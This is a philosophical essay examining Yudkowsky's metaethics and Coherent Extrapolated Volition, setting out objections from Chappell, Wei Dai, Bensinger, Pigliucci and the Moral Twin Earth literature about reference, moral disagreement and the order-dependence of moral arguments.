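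A reader who agreed with Yudkowsky then tried to reconstruct his view. When X judges that Y should do Z, X is judging that Z solves a problem W. The machinery that X and Y share for judging what is desirable implicitly defines W. The term "W" is a rigid designator, so changing the machinery would not change the problem. Better information would bring X and Y closer to the solution, but it isn't what makes the solution moral. Although this is a reader's reconstruction, it captures the difference between Yudkowsky's view and Ord's summary.

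Ord was pleased to have something definite to question, and asked five things:

1. Does X have to be claiming that Y shares X's ultimate moral framework? People judge that a psychopath shouldn't kill even when they know he will never accept it.
2. What is it for an act to solve a problem that is really a list of questions? Saying "no" might leave you with a bit less fun and other people with a bit more.
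3. What if X and Y have no such machinery in common? Ord had thought that only the judge's machinery counted.
4. How does machinery "implicitly define" a problem?
5. Is W the problem a person would arrive at after all their thinking, or the one they have now, which includes a request to add whatever they could be convinced of?

The question about lists bears on Chappell's objection. Suppose that when the speaker says "no", the speaker loses two units of fun and three friends gain one unit each. The act is a net gain of one unit if everyone's fun counts equally, but a net loss of one if the speaker's counts double. Those are two different functions with the same items on their lists, so naming the items, as Yudkowsky does, doesn't specify which function he means. The fourth question is close to Chappell's own. The fifth is how far to idealize the speaker, which Yudkowsky had already written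 about at some length.

### What Fred would want

Four years before the metaethics posts, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) set out what he thought a powerful AI should aim at. The essay specifies one way of idealizing a person, though it isn't a theory of what moral words mean. It relies on extrapolation, which here means working out what people would judge or want if they knew more, had thought more and had heard more of the relevant arguments.

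In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him. Fred wants box B in the sense that Yudkowsky calls volition.

In a harder example, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never an appropriate reason to kill. If his hatred faded, as he hopes it will, the thought of the murder would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Here Yudkowsky does decide which part of a mind is the fault, by asking what Fred himself would want to be like. But the same test would remove a man's pity if he despised it and wanted to be harder.

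For humanity as a whole, the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It should act where those wishes agree, and require more agreement to steer people towards something specific than to prevent something. The essay also says that the extrapolation should proceed as people would wish it to.

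Yudkowsky uses that last condition to guard against an arbitrary choice of method. He points out that anyone can *call* a process an extrapolation of Fred's volition, even one that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and reads a message in its waving leaves. He thinks Fred would object to that, and no doubt Fred would. But the condition may not settle the choice between more plausible methods. Suppose one method gives great weight to Fred's loyalty to his family and another to his sense of fairness. Each might produce an improved Fred who approves of the method that produced him. Both methods would then pass the test, and Fred as he is now may have no opinion about which to use.

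Yudkowsky expected some of this. He uses "spread" when a person's extrapolated volition is unpredictable or random, and "muddle" when it contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only until he has one. He also imagines Fred, who comes from a remote people that has never heard of AI. If Fred studied for years and then wrote an AI, Yudkowsky thought, different possible future Freds would probably write different ones. When spread and muddle make the result too chaotic, the AI must not guess, and should instead leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

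### When the order of arguments matters

A commenter addressed as jsalvati had offered Chappell a practical way to tell whether Bob has miscalculated or is talking about a different subject from Sally. Bob will correct a miscalculation once someone shows it to him, but if his function differs from Sally's, the two will become enemies.

Chappell replied with a case of path-dependence. Suppose people could correct Bob in several ways, each leading him to a different conclusion that no further argument would change. There seems to be no fact about which conclusion was the true output of the morality he started with. Chappell also worried that, on Yudkowsky's account, nobody could be *stubbornly* wrong. If Bob held contradictory moral beliefs and no argument could change them, the contradictions would apparently be part of his morality, and he would be computing it correctly.

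Yudkowsky could partly answer the problem of stubbornness by idealizing away whatever stops Bob from taking in an argument, such as pride or tiredness. He would then need to explain which kinds of resistance to set aside, because some people resist arguments for torture, and we don't usually consider that a malfunction.

In *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy on LessWrong, objected to Yudkowsky's recent description of morality as logic in *By Which It May Be Judged*. Dai argued that logic has a method for checking proofs, and once we have verified a proof in a consistent system, we needn't worry that another proof will establish the opposite. Moral arguments have no such guarantee, and people overturn them with other moral arguments all the time. For all we know, Dai wrote, someone reasoning about fairness "may just be taking a random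 walk" from one conclusion to the next, and would have reached a different conclusion after hearing the same arguments in another order or another mood.

Suppose Ann has enough money either to pay for her daughter's piano lessons or to save a stranger's life abroad. She accepts any argument she finds persuasive, unless it contradicts something she has already concluded. Two arguments would persuade her. The philosopher Peter Singer's pond argument is that she would ruin her shoes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, and distance makes no moral difference, so she should save the stranger. The parent argument is that a mother who cared no more for her own child than for any other would be a bad mother, so she may pay for the lessons.

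| Order in which Ann hears them | What she accepts | What she rejects | Her final view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond, then parent | Pond | Parent | She must save the stranger |
| Parent, then pond | Parent | Pond | She may pay for the lessons |

Ann knows the same facts and has heard the same arguments in both rows, and repeating them won't change her mind. "What Ann would conclude after hearing every argument" therefore doesn't pick out a single answer. Unlike her conclusion, the total of a column of figures is the same whether you add from the top or from the bottom.

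Ann might be embarrassed to learn that her view depended on which argument she heard first, and want a better rule. But she would have to choose one, and she might find several attractive. Yudkowsky could say that r settles only those questions on which every order of the arguments gives the same verdict. That would leave the question of the piano lessons open, but r might still imply that slavery is wrong. Nobody could check this by trying every order, though, since even ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders.

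Real people show something of this effect. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas changed people's judgments, and changed professional philosophers' judgments about as much as anyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. These were quick answers to a questionnaire, so they don't show what the same people would conclude after years of reflection, but they make it hard to assume that the effect of order would disappear.

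Rob Bensinger, who commented as RobbBB, thought Dai had misread the word "logical". He took Yudkowsky to mean roughly "abstract", in the sense that fairness isn't located anywhere, just as the set of prime numbers isn't. He separated three claims. The first is that we can construct precise versions of moral terms that are reasonable candidates for their meaning, as biologists might define "dog" by its genome. The second is that these versions don't commit us to anything magical, and the third is that it is useful to keep talking in moral terms once we have them.

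Bensinger also thought that bad reasoning about a subject doesn't discredit the subject, and he compared present-day moralists to rival Pythagorean cults. The Pythagoreans had no rigorous definition of number and disagreed about whether irrational numbers exist. They might even have answered differently in different moods, but later mathematicians were still able to make the idea of number precise.

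This reply is a good one to anyone who thinks morality is beyond careful reasoning, but Dai said he had claimed only that we don't yet know how to reason carefully about it and that doing so may be impossible. He also pointed out that the reasoning we use to choose a precise definition is different from the reasoning we use once we have one. In some fields we can at least expect the right definition to be simple, which helps us look for it, but he thought human values may well be complex.

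Bensinger also conceded a good deal to Chappell in his comparison with the Pythagoreans. He allowed that the precise versions might not be what everyone means by words such as "fair", and he thought the rival cults would have to sharpen their concepts "before the questions they ask could be assigned determinate answers". If so, a speaker who says "right" today hasn't yet picked out a single function, and someone will have to choose among several good candidates. Yudkowsky claimed in 2008 that the speaker's word already refers to a single function.

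Yudkowsky joined the discussion and liked Bensinger's division. By "logical" he meant discourse that uses axioms to narrow down a universe of possible mathematical models. He said he had not given morality an "effective" description, one precise enough to apply without consulting one's own feelings. In his actual moral arguments, he appeals to "implicit and hopefully shared reasons-for-action". But he claimed that those reasons have an effective description, and that any idealized version of them would too.

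Dai asked what this added. If it meant only that some algorithm describes how people think about morality, that is true of how they think about anything, including literary criticism. If it meant that our reasons are axioms of a consistent system, nobody yet knows enough to say so. He wanted to know what procedure takes in moral arguments and implicit reasons and ends with a definite set of values. Ann's case shows why he needed to ask, because an exact description of her brain would include her habit of rejecting whatever contradicts her earlier conclusions. It would correctly predict both of her final views but give no reason to prefer either.

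### If a person's values don't cohere

An earlier LessWrong comment, apparently also by Dai, went further and argued that Yudkowsky's theory must be wrong. It read Yudkowsky as saying that "right" refers to the ideal morality a person would have after hearing all the arguments, to whatever extent that extrapolation is coherent. If a typical human's morality shows no coherence once extrapolated, which is possible, Yudkowsky's "right" would refer to nothing. The comment argued that "right" should still mean something in that case. The commenter had no rival theory, but thought that a correct one had to do at least as well as "my current (unextrapolated) preferences", and that "nothing" does worse.

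A reply in the thread questioned how anyone could draw so strong a conclusion from Yudkowsky's informal writings. The commenter agreed that better definitions of "extrapolation" and "coherence" might rescue the general approach. The phrase "to whatever extent" already allows "right" to refer in the areas where a person's values do hold together. "Bald" similarly has clear cases, although nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to count as bald. The objection therefore succeeds only if the failure is nearly total, and the commenter gives no evidence that it is. If the failure is milder, Yudkowsky could keep his verdict on slavery and admit that some questions have no answer, though his theory would then be narrower than the one he announced.

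The shutdown rule in the 2004 essay can't solve this problem. An AI that finds human wishes too chaotic can stop and wait for a programmer, but a woman facing a bomb has to cut one of the wires, and she wants to know which one she should cut now.

In December 2025 a commenter, apparently Dai again, wrote that Yudkowsky had been "too confident in his own metaethics", citing *Morality Isn't Logical* in support. The commenter added that nobody should try to solve such problems against a deadline to build the answers into an AI, especially while most professional philosophers think the answers are wrong. Another participant asked how much weight the philosophers' opinion deserved if their field rewards the wrong things. The charge of overconfidence doesn't depend on how many philosophers disagree with Yudkowsky. He told his readers that "right" refers to a fixed question, but he hasn't given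 them a way to tell which of Ann's two conclusions answers it.

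## Moral disagreement, relativism and fixed reference

If a speaker's own mind determines which function the word "right" refers to, two people with different minds may be talking about different things when they use it. Chappell raised this objection in August 2008. When Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, they are disagreeing. But Chappell argued that on Yudkowsky's account, what Bob says is true if Bob's own norms prohibit abortion. Sally can accept that they do and still think abortion is permissible, so she hasn't contradicted him. Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky's account was not an analysis of morality.

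Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that Bob can be wrong about what his own norms prohibit. Bob may falsely believe that a fetus is aware of the outside world. He may have settled on a definition of a person while confused about consciousness. Or he may have decided that his Christian upbringing shouldn't influence his moral views, without noticing that it still does. In each case, Bob's morality might permit abortion even though he says it doesn't.

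Bob can therefore be wrong, but a disagreement also needs a common subject. As in the dispute over Enamuh, if Bob and Sally mean the same function, or two functions that give the same answer about abortion, one of them must be wrong. Both are right only if Bob's function classifies abortion as wrong and Sally's classifies it as permissible.

Yudkowsky thinks people should assume that they share a standard until they have good evidence that they don't. If Bob's and Sally's functions turned out to conflict, they would learn that they had been wrong to think they were disagreeing. He gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips and another that wants only to make pencils. They might fight over a factory, but neither holds a mistaken belief that the other could correct, so in his view they aren't disagreeing. He calls it extreme to say the same about a fellow human being.

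Several commenters thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much people differ. When one asked how sure he was that most moral disputes come from ignorance, poor reasoning or some defect, he said he wasn't sure at all. But if human morals did fall into distinct kinds, he would expect the kinds to follow sex, age or brain damage rather than religion. His reason was that complex machinery such as a brain can evolve only if members of a species share the genes that build it. Another commenter imagined a machine that makes copies of whatever object it is handed. Two machines of this design, one given a paperclip and the other a pencil, would end up with goals as different as those of Yudkowsky's two AIs. If upbringing supplies some of people's terminal values in a similar way, a shared brain design doesn't guarantee a shared morality.

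Chappell explained that he was asking about a case in which Bob's norms really do prohibit abortion and Sally's really do permit it. He had never meant to say that Bob's norms were beyond dispute. He thought Bob and Sally could disagree even if no argument would move either of them, and that denying this was a "hefty bullet to bite". In his view, the concept of morality involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents.

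A commenter objected that this only moves the problem, since a pencil maximizer could understand human ethics perfectly and still not be "reasonable" in Chappell's sense. Chappell answered that some facts about what is reasonable have no further explanation. His example was a person who expects every pattern in nature to break because it has always held so far. He thought we would rightly call that person unreasonable, however consistent their beliefs were. The comparison has some force, because many people who find unexplained facts about moral reasons mysterious accept similar facts about evidence.

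### Water and the killer's language

In a 2011 LessWrong discussion of what Yudkowsky's theory was, Chappell offered a reading that some participants found much clearer than the original posts. His reading separates what a word refers to from what makes the word refer to it.

The usual example is "water", which people used for the clear liquid that falls as rain and fills rivers. That liquid is H₂O. Many philosophers, following Kripke and Hilary Putnam, say that if the rivers held a different chemical, XYZ, that looked and tasted the same, they would contain no water. The description "clear liquid in the rivers" fixed the word's reference to H₂O, but it isn't what the word means. "Water" is a rigid designator, so it picks out H₂O even when we describe a world where something else fills the rivers. "The first person to climb Everest" isn't rigid, because it would pick out somebody else if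 another climber had got there first.

Chappell suggested that Yudkowsky's "right" works like "water". "Right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are goods such as happiness and freedom. It means this because the speaker, suitably idealized, desires these goods. The desires fix the word's reference, but the speaker isn't talking about them. This explains the verdict on the pill, because a woman who imagines having a serial killer's desires is still describing the case in the language she actually speaks.

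A real killer with those desires would mean something slightly different by "right". When he said "Murder is right", he would be saying something true, and he and the woman would be talking past each other. The account therefore avoids one kind of relativism but keeps another. Nobody can make murder right by changing their desires, but what "right" means depends on who is speaking.

*Normative extrapolated volition*, a later statement of the theory on LessWrong, has the same structure. It identifies rightness with the result of extrapolating a person's actual brain at a particular moment. So if a sound argument later changes that person's mind, they are still asking the same moral question, but after a blow to the head they may mean something different by "right".

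Chappell thought the theory was false, but he granted it three virtues. It avoids the flaw in the AI that did what its programmer wanted, because it gives nobody a reason to instil desires that are easy to satisfy. It fits ordinary moral talk better than the simple view that "right" means "what I desire". And it needs nothing beyond the natural world.

### Could a person's deepest values be wrong?

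Chappell's first objection was a more general form of the one about Bob and Sally. He said that people can share the idea of a reason for acting and still disagree at the most basic level about what gives them reasons. One participant replied that uncertainty about our own values would make it seem that we disagree in this way even if we don't. Chappell then asked about people who know every fact and every consequence of their own values. On Yudkowsky's account, two such people could want different things but not disagree morally. Chappell thought they could still disagree morally, because both might be trying to match a standard outside themselves.

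Somebody challenged Chappell with an agent that wants to write the first 1,000 Fibonacci numbers on the Moon in mile-high digits, leaving out the 137th. The agent ignores anyone who tells it that the omission is arbitrary, because listening won't help it write the numbers. The example shows that a mind can be very capable and still indifferent to our reasons. Chappell had already accepted this. He claimed only that the agent might be wrong about what it has reason to do, even if nobody could persuade it.

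The second objection was that the theory makes people implausibly infallible. If "right" refers to whatever my idealized values favour, I can know without investigation that my fundamental values are right. The killer can know the same about his, in his own sense of "right". Defenders replied that I may be badly mistaken about what my fundamental values are. Chappell agreed, but said that this was a different kind of mistake, like a calculator getting its sum wrong. The theory still leaves no way for the calculator to be working on the wrong sum.

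One defender accepted this infallibility but argued that it hardly matters for human beings. An AI with a simple goal could read its own code and be certain what its version of "right" required, but people have to work out their values through argument. Still, many people think they can sensibly wonder whether their deepest values are on the right track. Wei Dai, who doubted that objective morality exists, said that he could and did question whether Yudkowsky's extrapolation was on the right track.

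Chappell said that an objective theory shouldn't let preferences fix the reference of moral words at all. A reader answered that no theory could be objective in that sense, because information about morality exists only in complex minds, and a paperclip maximizer's mind doesn't hold the same information. Chappell replied that this was no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to error theory, the view that moral claims purport to state objective facts but no such facts exist.

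LessWrong's statement of the theory compares rightness to heat. Physicists found that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and nobody needs to regard that as a poor substitute for real heat. Similarly, if a complicated function has nearly all the features we expected of rightness, we can keep using the word "rightness" for it. The theory does give up the idea that a valid moral argument must be able to persuade any mind, since a paperclip maximizer would hear the argument and go on making paperclips.

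Yudkowsky and an error theorist could agree completely about what the universe contains and disagree only about whether "rightness" is the correct name for this function, which is largely a verbal dispute. Chappell's disagreement with Yudkowsky is substantive, because Chappell thinks there are further facts about what we have reason to do. Neither Yudkowsky nor the error theorist accepts such facts.

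### Moral functionalism and Moral Twin Earth

Yudkowsky said in the 2011 discussion that the closest view he had found in standard philosophy was "moral functionalism", also known as "analytical descriptivism". The philosopher Frank Jackson developed it, partly with Philip Pettit. Jackson and Pettit (2023) explain in *Moral Functionalism* that moral words get their meanings from their places in folk morality, a theory that ordinary people already hold. Part of this theory covers which acts are right or wrong, for example that killing is typically wrong. Another part connects moral ideas with one another, for example that the best option is always permissible. The rest connects moral beliefs with behaviour, for example that people who come to believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

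To define "right", write all of folk morality as one long sentence and replace each moral word with a variable. Call the result T(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), and let *x*ᵢ be the variable that replaced "right". Then:

*y* is right if and only if there are properties *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ such that *y* has *x*ᵢ and T(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) is true.

The definition explains rightness without using moral words. Because people's present views include mistakes and inconsistencies, Jackson and Pettit would use *mature* folk morality, the theory that people would eventually converge on. This is close to Yudkowsky's extrapolation, but it starts from a shared theory rather than one person's brain.

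Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment against theories of this family. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), they criticize philosophers who treat "good" and "right" like scientific names for natural kinds, such as "water". Moral Twin Earth is an imagined planet almost exactly like ours, where people also use "right" to praise acts and to decide what to do. But whatever fixes the reference of moral words there picks out a different property. In Chappell's version, in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), our word refers to maximizing happiness, and theirs refers to obeying Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that you should act only on principles you could will everyone to follow.

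| Word | What it refers to on Earth | What it refers to on the twin planet | Do the speakers seem to disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" | H₂O | XYZ | No |
| "Right" | Maximizing happiness | Obeying the categorical imperative | Yes |

Suppose an Earthling says that it is right to push one man in front of a runaway trolley to save five, and a Twin Earthling says that it isn't. If the theory is correct, both statements may be true because they are about different properties. Yet the two speakers seem to be arguing about the same thing, whereas people from the two planets don't seem to be when they discuss water. This casts doubt on the comparison between "right" and "water" in Chappell's reading of Yudkowsky.

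A naturalist might answer that people on both planets would reach the same morality if they were idealized. Chappell thinks this answer faces a dilemma. If idealizing only means adding information and removing inconsistencies, different starting points can lead to different consistent moralities. If it means making people properly sensitive to moral reasons, the naturalist has to say which morality is correct before the procedure begins. Yudkowsky avoids the dilemma by not claiming that every possible mind would converge. But if the two planets' moralities stayed different after extrapolation, he would have to say that the Earthling and the Twin Earthling aren't disagreeing, as he said about the paperclip and pencil maximizers.

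Some philosophers accept this result, and Michael Rubin's 2014 paper *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* is named after their response. The result is easier to accept for paperclip maximizers than for the twins, who deliberate, praise and blame one another much as we do. Jackson and Pettit allow that people on Earth may turn out to hold several mature moralities, in which case some of our moral disputes would be merely verbal. They add that every theory faces this possibility, since whether two people mean the same thing by a word is an empirical question.

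Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat* (2024), deny that a real disagreement requires shared meanings. They imagine Kano, who knows a match will start when it next rains. He sees storm clouds to the east and says the match will begin soon. Sonya replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Both sentences could be true, but Sonya and Kano still disagree about when the match will start. Similarly, an Earthling and a Twin Earthling could mean different things by "obligatory" and still hold conflicting beliefs about closely related matters. This would help Yudkowsky with most real arguments, but not with Chappell's pair who know everything, because they have no conflicting beliefs left.

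One could also look for a common subject at a higher level. *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* (2023) considers the suggestion that both planets' moral words refer to whatever satisfies important human needs. The two moral codes would then be rival ways of meeting those needs, but both might meet them perfectly, just as people might be fully nourished by either potatoes and maize or rice and fish. The speakers would share a subject, but that wouldn't settle whether they should push the man.

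### Three people and a pie

Yudkowsky restated his position in December 2012 in *By Which It May Be Judged*. In this version of his pie example, three people find a pie at the same moment in unclaimed territory. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Xannon thinks fairness means giving equal weight to everyone's ideas of what is fair. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy because nobody baked the pie or has any other special claim to it, and in a case this simple, fairness is just equal division.

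Yudkowsky says that Xannon's definition is circular, like defining a number as whatever anyone thinks is a number. This is a good answer to Xannon, who has asked a Type 2 question. Zaire might complain that Yudkowsky has defined fairness to suit himself. Yudkowsky compares his definition to the axioms of arithmetic, which establish what the conversation is about. If Zaire attaches the word "fair" to a different function, he and Yancy want different things rather than disagreeing about fairness. This description may be accurate, but it gives Zaire no reason to hand over any pie.

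Yudkowsky then argues that rightness is logical, not physical. Atheists often say that morality can't come from God, because slaughtering babies wouldn't become good if God commanded it. Yudkowsky extends the argument to everything physical. If a stone tablet listed what is right, recarving it wouldn't make killing babies good either. He thinks no physical change would make it good, and infers that "right" must refer to something logical, since logical truths are the ones we can't coherently imagine being false.

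The argument works against the idea that a stone tablet could determine what is right, but it doesn't establish that rightness is logical. Chappell's unexplained facts about reasons would also stay the same if somebody recarved a tablet. On Kripke's view, so would the truth that water is H₂O, although chemists discovered it by experiment. A rigid word gives the same result whatever it refers to, because we still use it in our own sense when we describe the altered world.

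Yudkowsky nevertheless rejected the label "rigid designation", which several philosophers had suggested to him. He took it to mean that the sound of a word has a built-in power to refer. He wrote that someone who thinks of geometry when they hear "numbers" hasn't said anything false and has only attached the sound to a different thing.

Commenters with some knowledge of philosophy told Yudkowsky that he had misunderstood rigid designation. The term describes how a word behaves, within one language, when speakers talk about other possible situations. "George Washington" refers to the same man even in a story where his parents call him something else. The term doesn't imply that those sounds refer to him in every language. Yudkowsky said that he would like to delete the paragraph, but that somebody else would then tell him his essay was just a rigid-designation theory. The dispute was about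 terminology, and it mostly ended when Chappell explained how desires could fix a word's reference without being what the word is about. Yudkowsky replied, "This all does sound good to me", though he still wanted someone to explain reference itself in more basic terms.

### Logic all the way down

In the post, Yudkowsky claims that moral judgment is "logic all the way down". If you ask whether it is *really* better to do what is right than to make paperclips, he says, the word "better" refers to a function that ranks life and consciousness above paperclips. If you ask whether that function is arbitrary, "arbitrary" refers to another function of ours, under which maximizing paperclips has no justification. A paperclip maximizer doesn't compute any of these functions, so it neither accepts nor rejects the answers.

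The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) agrees with Yudkowsky about the pie, but argues in *LessWrong on morality and logic* that Yudkowsky simply assumed that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. Logic needs axioms, and Pigliucci thinks the axioms of morality come from the biology of social animals like us. He considers moral reasoning a kind of applied logic that rests on contingent facts about human nature.

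Some of Pigliucci's readers suspected that he disagreed with Yudkowsky less than he thought. One, Ian Pollock, suggested that facts about human biology explain why we care about this particular logical function and not about paperclips. Yudkowsky could consistently agree, because on Chappell's reading biology helps to fix which function "right" refers to, and logic then determines what follows from the function and the facts. Pigliucci answered that Yudkowsky couldn't admit this and still say "all the way down", so this part of their disagreement was about a slogan.

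Pigliucci and Yudkowsky also differ over how to describe creatures whose nature is unlike ours. Pigliucci holds that morality, unlike numbers, has no essence and is a contingent concept for contingent beings. Suppose evolution had produced intelligent animals that felt no concern for their young. Pigliucci's view suggests that a different morality would apply to them. Yudkowsky would say that these animals were doing something other than what is right, and that they wouldn't care. The two could predict the same behavior but would judge the neglect of the young differently.

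LessWrong commenters also argued about whether the theory is moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, or subjectivism, the view that moral statements are about people's attitudes. One complained that everyone seemed to be "playing word games to avoid being moral subjectivists", since our attitudes determine what "right" refers to. Another replied that English speakers determine what "water" refers to, but statements about water aren't statements about English speakers. The reply is correct, so the theory isn't subjectivist in that sense, but it isn't objective in Chappell's sense either. If Bob's morality, fully worked out, condemns abortion and Sally's permits it, Chappell would say that one of them is wrong about abortion, whereas Yudkowsky would say that each has correctly answered a different question.
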